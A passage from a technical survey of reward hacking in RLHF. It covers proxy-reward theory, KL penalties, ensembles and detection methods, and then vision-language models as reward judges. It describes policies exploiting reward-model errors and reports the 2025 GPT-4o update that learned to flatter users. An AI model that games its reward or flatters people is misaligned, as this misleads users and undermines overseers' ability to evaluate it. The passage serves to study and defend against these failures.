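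This changes once the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. Its proxy reward is 0.9 and its true reward is 1.9. If it switches to always cleaning only the attic, its proxy reward rises to 1 while its true reward falls to 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If policies may act at random, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy does each thing, and small changes in probability can make the policy do more of one thing and less of another. If two such sums never move in opposite directions under these changes, their weights must be in the same proportions. The same result holds for only the policies that already score well on the proxy.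 With a finite list of policies, some unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward always exists, but finding it requires knowing a good deal about the true reward.

The result has limited practical force because the definition counts any conflict between proxy and true reward, however small or unlikely. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward counts as hackable partly because some policy could neglect the dishes and solve climate change, but training will not find that policy. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict. They recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before deploying it.

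*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a narrower definition, which counts reward hacking only when the optimised policy has a lower true reward than the policy it started from. On the best-of-n curve above, the true reward starts falling at $d = 1.67$, but hacking by this definition begins at $d = 3.33$.

### When a KL penalty gives no protection

Since almost every proxy is hackable, developers use a KL penalty to limit how far the policy moves, but the penalty may be too small to stop the policy from exploiting errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. They show that the outcome depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve falls, as with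 large financial losses.

Imagine a policy that behaves normally except that, with probability $1/t$, it produces an answer with an error above $t$. This raises the average proxy reward by at least about 1, whatever $t$ is. The cost in KL divergence depends on how often the starting policy produced such answers:

| Size of error, $t$ | How often the policy uses it | KL cost if such errors had probability $1/t^3$ | KL cost if such errors had probability $e^{-t}$ |
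|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 1.00 |

With the heavy tail in the third column, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero, so no fixed coefficient on the KL penalty is large enough to cancel the gain in proxy reward. The policy could gain 100 points on the proxy this way as easily as 1. But it still behaves like the starting policy almost all the time, so its average true reward hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such policies exist whenever the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, but not that training will find them.

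If the reward model's error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty enough can make the true reward as high as one likes. This can fail if the error depends on the true reward. Suppose the reward model makes large errors on answers of middling quality and none on very good or very bad ones. The highest scores then come almost entirely from overrated middling answers, however strict the selection, even though the errors average zero at every level of quality.

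Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for answers written by a chatbot looked roughly normally distributed. Its scores for random text were ambiguous but consistent with light tails. They also searched for strings that got unusually high scores. A policy that used the best string they found in 1 per cent of its answers would have had a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from the original model and raised the average reward by only about 0.02, though a stronger search might find a worse string.

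Light tails seem to rule out the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the decline occurs because the features that earn undeserved reward also make answers worse, so error and true reward aren't independent. If so, the usual KL penalty can't by itself explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

Developers can remove heavy tails by limiting the reward to a fixed range when extreme scores have no real meaning. But the limit can also misspecify the reward. In a share-trading system with capped rewards, for example, a large loss and a ruinous one can receive the same penalty.

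### Training the reward model while the policy moves

Developers can also keep correcting the reward model as the policy changes. Fresh labels correct overrated behaviour well, because the policy produces plenty of it for judges to see. They are much worse at correcting underrated behaviour. Suppose a chatbot can answer in three styles:

| Style | True reward | Reward model's first score | Score after new labels |
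|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Brief | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| With a worked example | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The policy first learns to flatter. Judges reject the flattery, the refitted reward model gives it a lower score, and the policy switches to brief answers. By then it has stopped giving worked examples, so nobody labels any and their score stays at 0. The policy stays at a true reward of 1, and every new label agrees with the reward model's scores. To escape this loop, the developer has to include some answers for labelling that the current policy wouldn't choose, such as samples from the starting policy.

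Old labels can go further if the developer reweights them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats over-optimisation as a consequence of fitting the reward model to the starting policy's answers and then using it on a different policy's answers. The remedy is to refit it at intervals, giving more weight to answers that the current policy is more likely to produce:

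$$w(\tau) = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}$$

One method reweights the old labels to match the policy's current output. If flattering answers have gone from 1 per cent of the output to 50 per cent, each old label on a flattering answer counts 50 times. The method needs no new labels and improved significantly on baseline methods in summarisation and chatbot tasks. But counting ten labels as 500 does not correct the mistakes in them, and if a style never appeared in the old data, there are no labels to reweight.

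For fresh labels, the fitted curve gives a rough idea of what each round is worth. Suppose the policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each. Gao and colleagues calculate that the final true reward is

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d + b \log k)$$

With $a = 1$, $b = 0.3$ and $d = 10$, a single reward model gives 3.1. Two rounds give 5.2, four give 7.3 and eight give 9.3. Each doubling adds the same amount, so going from four rounds to eight requires four new reward models for the same gain that came from adding the second. The extra rounds also don't reduce the ordinary selection of random error, which lowers $a$.

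The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as accurate around the current policy as the first was around the starting policy, which probably requires collecting as many labels each time. With a fixed budget, more rounds mean fewer labels in each. If 10,000 comparisons were split among ten separate reward models, each would get 1,000, below the threshold at which Gao and colleagues saw much learning. Developers can avoid that by keeping the earlier labels, but each new reward model is then fitted partly to behaviour that the policy no longer produces.

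It is reasonable to space the rounds by equal numbers of training steps. In the gold-model experiments without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. A developer who can measure the gap on new labels can do better by collecting more labels when the gap widens.

### Ensembles

An ensemble of reward models makes exploitation harder if its members make different mistakes. Suppose three models score an ordinary answer 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and an answer that exploits an error in the first model 6.0, 1.0 and 0.5. The averages are 2.0 and 2.5, so training on the average favours the exploiting answer. Training on the lowest score favours the ordinary answer, by 1.9 to 0.5.

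Coste, Anwar and colleagues compared such rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). With best-of-n sampling, they saw no over-optimisation when they used either the lowest score or an average with a penalty for disagreement. The plain average led to over-optimisation when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it. The KL penalty helped more here than in Gao and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because the ensemble had already removed the errors that were easiest to exploit. The judge was again a gold model, so the experiments tested only the reward models' errors in imitating it.

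Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that optimising a policy against one reward model often failed to improve its score from another trained on the same data. An ensemble of reward models can use this kind of disagreement. But the members still shared some errors, which policies exploited, and adding more members can't remove them. Ensembles generalised better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in the random seed for finetuning, but few developers can afford to pretrain a language model several times.

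Some ensembles save compute by sharing most of the network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a 1.3-billion-parameter model with three output layers that each produce a score. Measured against a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, it closed much of the gap between ordinary training and a full ensemble of three. The three output layers use the same internal features, so a feature that misleads one will often mislead all of them. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), a later comparison found that ensemble members with small trainable additions throughout the network resisted reward hacking better than members that differed only in a final layer.

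### Finding the answers that need checking

Two methods from late 2025 look for suspicious answers instead of trying to score every answer correctly. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) starts with a reward model called InfoRM. To discard features such as length when they have no bearing on the preference, InfoRM compresses each answer into an internal code that must predict the preference labels while keeping as little other information as possible.

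They noticed that answers exploiting the reward model lay far from the starting policy's answers in this code. They measure this with the Mahalanobis distance, which counts how unusual a deviation is given the normal spread in that direction:

$$D^2 = (h - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)$$

Here $h$ is the answer's code, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the codes for the starting policy's answers. A deviation of 3 counts as 1 in a direction where the standard deviation is 3, but as 6 where it is 0.5. If the codes follow a normal distribution, $D^2$ gives the probability that an answer from the starting policy would lie at least that far from the mean. The method flags any answer for which this probability is below 1 per cent. Developers can use the share of flagged answers, which should start at about 1 per cent, to decide when to stop training. They can also reduce the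 reward by a penalty for distance. This penalty allows new wording as long as the code stays typical of the starting policy, so it restricts the policy less than a KL penalty does.

Miao and colleagues found the pattern across 4 language models and 15 datasets. They used GPT-4 to identify the answers that exploited the reward model, so an exploit that GPT-4 missed would not count against the method. The compression may also keep a misleading feature that predicts the labels perfectly, as brightness did in the earlier example. Distance measures how unusual an answer is rather than how bad it is, so the method could also flag an excellent answer of a kind the starting policy never gave.

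Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, use conflict between the reward model and the starting policy to decide which answers people should label. For each prompt they sample several answers and compare each one's reward with its log-probability, after putting both on the same scale:

$$\text{conflict}(\tau) = \left| \frac{r_\phi(\tau) - \mu_r}{\sigma_r} - \frac{\log \pi_0(\tau) - \mu_\pi}{\sigma_\pi} \right|$$

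The means and standard deviations of reward and log-probability come from the sampled answers. An answer whose reward is 2 standard deviations above the mean and whose log-probability is 1.5 below has a conflict score of 3.5. People label the answers with the highest conflict scores, the developer refits the reward model, and policy training resumes.

When the reward model and the starting policy disagree about an answer, one of them may be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. In one example, the reward model gave a score of 3.48 to a cautious reply to a question about hiding violence from the police. In another, it gave 3.91 to instructions for secretly dumping toxic chemicals, a kind of harm missing from its training data. The starting policy gave both answers low log-probabilities, −462 and −412. The reward model was right about the first answer and badly wrong about the second,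 but only a human label could distinguish the two cases.

In tests on two alignment tasks, labelling a small set of high-conflict answers, where the policy and reward model strongly disagreed, improved the policy even when the original reward model was biased. The method assumes that the starting policy is good enough for its agreement with the reward model to be mostly safe. If the policy tends to flatter and the reward model scores flattery highly, the two agree and the method doesn't select those answers for labelling. The answers also come from the policy before it trains, so the first round can't include exploits that the policy learns only during training.

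### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, because the model had learned to please its users too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update was released on 25 April, and the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version three days later. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

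The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen without any signal becoming less accurate:

| Answer | Primary reward | Thumbs reward | Total with 20% weight on thumbs | Total with 50% weight on thumbs |
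|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

If the thumbs signal gets more than about 44 per cent of the weight, the flattering answer scores higher overall than the honest one. Policy training would then favour flattery, even though the primary reward model still scores the honest answer higher.

The fault was closer to misspecification than to misgeneralisation, because a model that predicted the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings perfectly would have had the same effect. The ratings record whether someone liked an answer at that moment, and people often like being agreed with. OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

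The thumbs signal may not have been the only cause. A news report, *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update*, quotes OpenAI as also naming changes to memory and fresher data. This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, not a controlled experiment, so it can't show how much each change contributed.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI's offline evaluations didn't catch the model's sycophancy. OpenAI had told its testers to look at tone and style but hadn't explicitly told them to check for sycophancy. Some of them still felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because it had done well in A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one.

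The A/B tests had much the same weakness as the new reward signal, since both depended on what users liked in the short term. The testers' unease was the only evidence from a different source, and OpenAI gave it less weight.

OpenAI said it would change its training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. It still described thumbs data as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers any training on thumbs-up data risky because he doubts that anyone understands all the ways it can go wrong.

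## Ways of using a vision-language model as the judge

Most of the remedies described so far keep the reward model and make its errors harder to exploit. When the judge is a VLM, a developer can also ask whether the reward model is needed at all. Researchers have used VLMs as judges in four ways:

| Use of the VLM | What the VLM supplies | What the program trains | What disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
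| Training a reward model | Comparisons or ratings | A reward model, then the policy | The human judge |
| Image-text similarity | Numerical codes for an image and a sentence | The policy | The labels and the reward model |
| Prompted scores | A verdict on success or a progress score | The policy | The reward model |
| Training the policy on comparisons | Comparisons | The policy | The reward model and the reinforcement learning |

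### Training a reward model on the VLM's answers

RL-VLM-F prompts the VLM twice for each pair of images. The first prompt requests a description of both images and any difference in how well they achieve the goal. The second includes that description and requests a label: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is, and −1 if the answer is unclear or there is no difference. Pairs labelled −1 are discarded. When Wang and colleagues requested the label in a single step, success fell on three of the four tasks they tried.

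After that, the method is the same as ordinary RLHF, with three small image networks as the reward model. The vision-language model replaces only the human judge, so the reward model can still be misspecified or misgeneralise.

The resulting policies matched or outperformed those trained on labels from the simulator's own reward on six of seven tasks. The one where they did better was sweeping a cube into a hole. Wang and colleagues suspect that the simulator's reward was at fault, because it included a bonus for grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require. In such experiments, flaws in the hand-written reward carry over into the labels treated as true.

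*Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* replaces the comparisons with ratings, in a method called ERL-VLM. The VLM sees one image or clip and rates the attempt as, for example, bad, average or good. A comparison takes twice as many images as a rating. If both attempts failed, comparing them also conveys little, and the VLM may report a difference that doesn't exist.

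Ratings need a different link between scores and labels. The program rescales the reward model's score for a clip to a number $R$ between 0 and 1, and divides that range at boundaries $B_0 = 0 \le B_1 \le \dots \le B_n = 1$. The predicted probability of rating $i$ is then

$$P(i) \propto \exp\big[-(R - B_i)(R - B_{i+1})\big]$$

The product in the exponent is negative only when $R$ lies between the two boundaries, so that interval's rating is the most likely. With boundaries at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, a score of 0.5 makes "average" the most likely rating. The program sets the boundaries so that the number of clips in each interval matches the number of times the VLM gave the corresponding rating.

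Early in training, nearly every attempt was bad, so some batches of training data contained only one rating, and the reward model learned to always predict the most common rating. The remedy was to include every rating in each batch and give rare ratings more weight.

The researchers also replaced the cross-entropy loss with absolute error, to limit the damage from the VLM's mistakes. If the reward model assigns a probability of 1 per cent to the rating the VLM returns, the cross-entropy is 4.6, over six times its value at 50 per cent. The absolute error is only about twice as large at 1 per cent as at 50 per cent, so a few badly wrong labels have less influence. Of the changes they tested, replacing the loss helped most.

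The choice of rating scale is another assumption that can be wrong. Two rating levels worked best for sweeping an object into a hole, where the object is either in or out, while three worked best for the drawer task, where the drawer can be half open. Performance fell on both tasks with four levels, probably because the VLM used the finer scale inconsistently.

The advantage of ratings was clearest when queries were scarce. In ALFRED, a simulator of household tasks, 20 tasks shared 1,500 queries, or 75 each. Policies trained using comparisons learned almost nothing, while those trained using ratings learned all four types of task. On a real robot arm, ERL-VLM opened a drawer in 60 per cent of trials, compared with 37 per cent for a policy rewarded only at the end of each demonstration and 23 per cent for one that copied the demonstrations.

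Fitting a reward model to the VLM's answers lets a policy train for many steps on relatively few answers. In ERL-VLM, a simulated arm trained for a million steps on 10,000 VLM answers, one for every 100 steps. Because the reward model is fitted to many answers, some of the VLM's random mistakes also cancel out.

### Measuring similarity between an image and a sentence

Another approach uses a number computed inside the VLM instead of asking the VLM a question. CLIP, a widely used VLM, has one network that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for text. Its developers trained the networks on captioned images so that the vectors for an image and its caption point in similar directions.

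Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this similarity as the reward, a method they call VLM-RM. Let $x$ be the vector for the current image and $g$ the vector for a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$R = \frac{x \cdot g}{\lVert x \rVert\, \lVert g \rVert}$$

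The cosine similarity between the sentence's vector and the image's vector is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The program encodes the sentence once and then encodes only each new image, so it can give the policy a reward at every step. The method uses no labels, so it doesn't require fitting a reward model or making the Bradley-Terry assumption.

But the cosine depends on everything in the image, including things that have nothing to do with kneeling. To reduce their influence, Rocamonde and colleagues add a baseline sentence describing the ordinary scene, such as "a humanoid robot". Its vector is $b$, and all three vectors now have length 1. The corrected reward is

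$$R_\alpha = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big\lVert \alpha\,\text{proj}(x) + (1-\alpha)\,x - g \big\rVert^2$$

where $\text{proj}(x)$ is the nearest point to $x$ on the straight line through $b$ and $g$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. To see what this does, split the gap between $x$ and $g$ into a distance $u$ along the line and a distance $v$ to the side of it. The formula becomes

$$R_\alpha = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(u^2 + (1-\alpha)^2 v^2\big)$$

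With $\alpha = 0$ this equals the cosine. As $\alpha$ rises, sideways differences count for less. Some invented distances show how the correction can reverse a ranking:

| Image | $u$ | $v$ | Reward with $\alpha = 0$ | Reward with $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeling, unusual background | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Standing, ordinary background | 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.32 | 0.74 |

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 would ignore the sideways distance, but some information relevant to kneeling may lie off the line. Rocamonde and colleagues found that most intermediate values worked better than either extreme.

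They trained a simulated humanoid on eight poses, without the correction. It succeeded in every run on five of them, including kneeling, the splits and the lotus position. It put its hands on its hips in 64 per cent of runs, and never crossed its arms or stood on one leg. They suspect that CLIP couldn't distinguish the two arm poses from ordinary standing, and that the robot's round feet made standing on one leg difficult or impossible. One of the researchers judged the runs, and the team acknowledges that this basic procedure might be biased.

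Nobody had fitted a reward model, but something much like misgeneralisation still occurred. CLIP was trained on captioned pictures, most of which looked unlike the simulator's plain graphics. With the original graphics, the humanoid learned to kneel in 36 per cent of runs. More realistic colours and textures raised this to 91 per cent, and a better camera angle raised it to 100 per cent. The humanoid learned to kneel only with the largest of four CLIP models.

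Rocamonde and colleagues warn that the reward will be misspecified if the sentence leaves out part of what the person wants, or if the VLM generalises poorly. The second fault is closer to misgeneralisation, and it lies in a model that the developer didn't train. Fixing it with new labels would mean finetuning the VLM, which gives up the method's main convenience.

Results on robot arms have been uneven. Wang and colleagues used CLIP's similarity scores and solved only their easiest task, balancing a pole on a cart. The ERL-VLM paper reports better results with CLIP than theirs, but success fluctuated during training.

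### Asking for a score

The most literal form of direct querying is to show the VLM an image or clip, ask whether the task is done or how nearly done it is on a scale from 0 to 1, and use the answer as the reward. Unlike CLIP's similarity score, the answer can draw on the VLM's ability to describe and reason about a scene, and the prompt can be much more detailed than a caption.

The robot experiments described so far provide little evidence about using a VLM's judgments directly as the reward. Wang and colleagues got worse policies from scores than from comparisons on all seven tasks, but the reward came from a network that predicted the scores, so the result doesn't show how the raw scores would have performed. Rocamonde and colleagues cite 2023 work that finetuned the VLM Flamingo to detect success but did not train policies on the model's verdicts.

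Prompted scores can be wrong and policies may exploit their errors, but cost is a more immediate obstacle. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, needed about 10 hours to collect 10,000 comparisons from Gemini, Google's VLM. That is 3.6 seconds each, within the three to five seconds that the human judges took in the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues. At the same rate, a verdict on each of a million training steps would take

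$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 3.6 \text{ seconds} = 1{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

or about six weeks. A VLM is therefore not necessarily faster than a person, though it doesn't get tired and developers can run many copies at once. Running copies in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of queries to pay for. Each of these comparisons also involved six images and two stages of questions, so a score for a single image should be quicker.

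A developer can save much more time by querying the vision-language model only at the end of each attempt. If an attempt lasts 200 steps, a million steps contain 5,000 attempts, and judging them all would take 5 hours at the same rate. But the policy is then trained on one verdict per 200 actions, which doesn't show which of them led to success. A reward model avoids this trade-off because it can score every step in almost no time.

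### Training the policy on the comparisons themselves

Luu and colleagues' own method, PLARE, uses comparisons instead of scores. It takes pairs of clips from a fixed set of recorded attempts, shows Gemini the first, middle and last frame of each clip, and asks which clip shows the task done better. It then trains the policy on Gemini's answers using contrastive preference learning, which Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues developed for human judges in *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023).

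The technique replaces ordinary RLHF's assumption that judges compare the total reward in each clip. Suppose a robot earns reward only for reaching a goal. In one clip it moves towards the goal and in another it moves away, but it doesn't reach the goal in either. Both totals are zero, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that judges will split evenly between the clips, although most people would prefer the first.

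*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that people compare clips by regret, meaning how far each departs from the best possible behaviour. Moving away from the goal then counts against a clip even if neither clip reaches it. This assumption described a set of collected human preferences better than total reward did, and it led to policies better aligned with those preferences.

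The regret of a clip is the sum, with its sign reversed, of the advantages of the actions in it. The advantage $A^*(s,a)$ measures how action $a$ in state $s$ compares with what the best policy would do. If the best policy also earns a bonus for keeping its actions varied, a known result links the two:

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\alpha$ is now the size of the bonus. The better an action is, the more often the best policy takes it, so the policy's own log-probabilities can stand in for the advantages. The score of a clip $\tau$ becomes

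$$S_\theta(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t\, \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

and the loss for a comparison in which the judge preferred $\tau^+$ to $\tau^-$ is

$$L(\theta) = -\log \frac{\exp S_\theta(\tau^+)}{\exp S_\theta(\tau^+) + \exp S_\theta(\tau^-)}$$

This is the loss that ordinary RLHF uses to fit a reward model, with $S_\theta$ in place of $r_\phi$. For clips of one action each, starting from the same state and with $\alpha = 1$, the predicted probability simplifies to

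$$P(a^+ \succ a^-) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a^+)}{\pi_\theta(a^+) + \pi_\theta(a^-)}$$

A policy that takes the preferred action 60 per cent of the time and the rejected one 20 per cent of the time predicts the judge's choice with 75 per cent confidence. Training raises the ratio of the preferred action's probability to the rejected one's. Hejna and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation, the method used for language models, is a special case in which each clip has one step and both clips start from the same state.

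This removes some difficulties. Because the policy's probabilities must add up to 1, they fix the zero point of the scores, which the labels alone would leave undetermined. The policy also isn't optimised against a reward model, so training can't search for new behaviour that the reward model overrates.

### The preference model inside the loss

The loss still contains a model of how the judge chooses, and that model can be misspecified. For example, the earlier judge picked action A over the more valuable action B 60 per cent of the time. If these are the only two actions and $\alpha = 1$, the loss is lowest when the policy also takes A 60 per cent of the time, so the policy matches the judge's choices and still undervalues B.

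*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) repeats the case against assuming that people compare total reward, but regret can also be the wrong assumption. Hejna and colleagues tested their regret-based method on small sets of human comparisons of simulated walking and hopping robots. On one hopping dataset it scored 109, compared with 89 for a method that fits a reward model, but on one walking dataset it scored 48, compared with 72. They suspect that the walking labels didn't follow regret because one person had supplied them using rules planned in advance. A VLM that sees three frames from each clip might also compare clips by something other than total reward or regret.

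Because Hejna and colleagues had only 100 or 500 human comparisons per dataset, they first trained a network to predict which of two whole clips a person would choose, then used its predictions to label more pairs for training the policy. This network is a feedback model but not a reward model, since it doesn't score individual moments. A VLM can label more pairs itself, so PLARE doesn't need this step.

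### When the policy does the generalising

Without a reward model, the policy itself has to extrapolate from the behaviour that judges saw. Suppose the judge has preferred one action to another and has never seen a third, and again let $\alpha = 1$. These two policies fit the label equally well:

| Policy | Preferred action | Rejected action | Unseen action | Loss | Loss with $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
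| Stays with judged actions | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Mostly takes the unseen action | 9% | 1% | 90% | 0.11 | 0.75 |

The loss depends only on the ratio between the first two actions, which is 9 to 1 in both rows. The unseen action could be excellent or disastrous, and the label does not favour the safer policy. This is the same ambiguity as in the brightness problem, but it is now in the policy's behaviour instead of in a separate score that a developer could inspect first.

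Hejna and colleagues add a correction that multiplies the rejected clip's score by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. In the single-action case, the prediction becomes

$$P = \frac{\pi_\theta(a^+)}{\pi_\theta(a^+) + \pi_\theta(a^-)^\lambda}$$

The last column of the table shows that the correction breaks the tie in favour of the policy that stays with judged actions, but it doesn't rule out unseen ones. A policy that splits its choices 9.9, 0.1 and 90 per cent would have a corrected loss of 0.28, slightly lower than the first policy's.

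Experiments with language models suggest such drift happens in practice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports a test with a toy decision tree and a single comparison between two sequences. Direct training moved a substantial share of the policy's probability onto sequences that were not in the data, while the probability of the two compared sequences fell.

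The same researchers trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using direct preference optimisation and two similar methods. Quality rose and then fell as they loosened the limit on KL divergence. When the limit was loose, the policies often performed best after a quarter of the training data. The smallest models began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no deterioration under one method, IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected answers. Correcting for length did not solve the problem.

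These policies had no reward model to exploit, so the decline must have another cause. The researchers attribute it to the loss function, which leaves too much undetermined. They also found that, after controlling for model size, a policy's accuracy at predicting preferences had almost no relation to the quality of its summaries. A developer who uses a direct method therefore has no better test than a reward model's held-out accuracy, and has to judge the policy's outputs.

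The models in this 2024 study were small, and summarising a post is a different task from moving a robot arm. But PLARE uses a loss from the same family, so its policies could deteriorate in the same way.

### The same labels with and without a reward model

Luu and colleagues' experiment is useful because they trained policies on the same VLM answers both with a reward model and without one. They used four simulated robot-arm tasks, each with 2,500 recorded attempts of which about half had succeeded, and 10,000 comparisons per task. For the reward-model version they adapted RL-VLM-F. They also ran contrastive preference learning on true labels, to see how much the VLM's mistakes cost. The table gives success rates in per cent, along with the share of the VLM's labels that were correct:

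| Task | Correct VLM labels | VLM labels, reward model | VLM labels, no reward model | True labels, no reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 70.0 | 67.4 | 84.9 | 87.0 |
| Sweep Into | 69.4 | 65.1 | 65.5 | 84.0 |
| Plate Slide | 80.7 | 49.0 | 58.7 | 57.0 |
| Door Open | 70.0 | 65.2 | 70.9 | 85.0 |
| Average | 72.5 | 61.7 | 70.0 | 78.3 |

On average, dropping the reward model gained 8.3 points, and correcting the labels gained another 8.3, but the gains varied widely between tasks. On Drawer Open, dropping the reward model accounted for almost all of the improvement. On Sweep Into, it gained only 0.4 points while correcting the labels gained 18.5, so a developer working on that task would have done much better to improve the judge.

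The share of wrong labels doesn't explain these differences. It was about 30 per cent on Drawer Open, Sweep Into and Door Open, yet correcting the labels gained 2 points on Drawer Open and 14 or more on the other two. It probably also matters which comparisons the VLM gets wrong, since consistent mistakes do more harm than scattered ones. On Plate Slide, the VLM judged 36 per cent of the pairs equal, and PLARE discarded them. This may have left the easier pairs and made the remaining labels more accurate.

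The comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward model, because the two versions also used different learning algorithms. The policies with a reward model were trained by implicit Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning from recorded data that also has to estimate the long-term value of actions. The others were trained by contrastive preference learning, which is supervised. When Luu and colleagues gave implicit Q-learning the similarity scores from CLIP instead, average success was 59.5 per cent, only 2 points lower than with the reward model. Implicit Q-learning may therefore have limited performance in both cases.

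Hejna and colleagues' results suggest the same. They compared the same two algorithms on accurate labels, without a VLM. When the policies received the simulator's measurements and each clip appeared in only one comparison, contrastive preference learning performed better on five of six tasks. When the policies received camera images instead, the two algorithms did about equally well on most tasks. Contrastive preference learning can therefore have an advantage even when there are no VLM errors for a reward model to amplify, though a change of inputs can remove it.

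RL-VLM-F was also at a disadvantage because it is designed to collect new comparisons as the policy improves, but here it had to learn from a fixed set of recordings. Luu and colleagues acknowledge that its reward model probably needed more tuning for this setting.

PLARE uses dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step, to limit the effect of wrong labels. Its average of 70.0 per cent comes from using the best dropout rate for each task, chosen from the final results. A single rate of 0.25 for every task would have given 68.7 per cent. The worst of the four rates tried would have given 64.9 per cent, still higher than the reward model's 61.7, so tuning explains only part of the gap.

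Each result is an average over four training runs, and results varied widely between runs. On Door Open, PLARE scored 70.9 with a spread of 6.7, and the reward-model version scored 65.2 with a spread of 10.3, so the 5.7-point gap could be chance. The figures are also averaged over only the best stretch of eight successive checkpoints, so a policy that improved and then deteriorated, as the language models did, would look the same in the table as one that stayed good.

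PLARE also had the highest success rates on two real robot arm tasks, picking up a banana and opening a drawer, with 1,000 comparisons per task. The reward-model version learned both tasks too, but the method using CLIP similarity scores failed completely. Each method had only 10 trials per task, and Luu and colleagues call the tasks simple.

Dropping the reward model saved little time overall. On Drawer Open, training took 0.4 hours without it and 1.3 hours with it, but both versions first needed the 10 hours of queries. The total fell by about 8 per cent, from 11.3 hours to 10.4.

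Fitting a reward model to the true labels on these four tasks would separate the explanations better. If success rose well above 61.7 per cent, the VLM's mistakes would account for much of the shortfall. If it hardly rose, the more likely causes would be the reward model's own errors or the reinforcement learning that followed.

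## What a directly queried vision-language model gets wrong

When a VLM's answers are used directly as the policy's reward, the VLM replaces the reward model, but someone else trained it for other purposes, mostly on images and text from the internet. Its mistakes, like a reward model's, can be divided into misspecification and misgeneralisation. One can distinguish them by showing a careful person the same task sentence and frames. If that person can't tell whether the attempt succeeded, the query is misspecified, and a better VLM wouldn't help. If the person can tell but the VLM still answers wrongly, the VLM has misgeneralised.

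### What the task sentence leaves out

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, trained a real robot arm with a VLM as the judge. The VLM received a video and a question asking whether the robot had completed the instruction. The researchers' own definitions of success were longer than the instructions:

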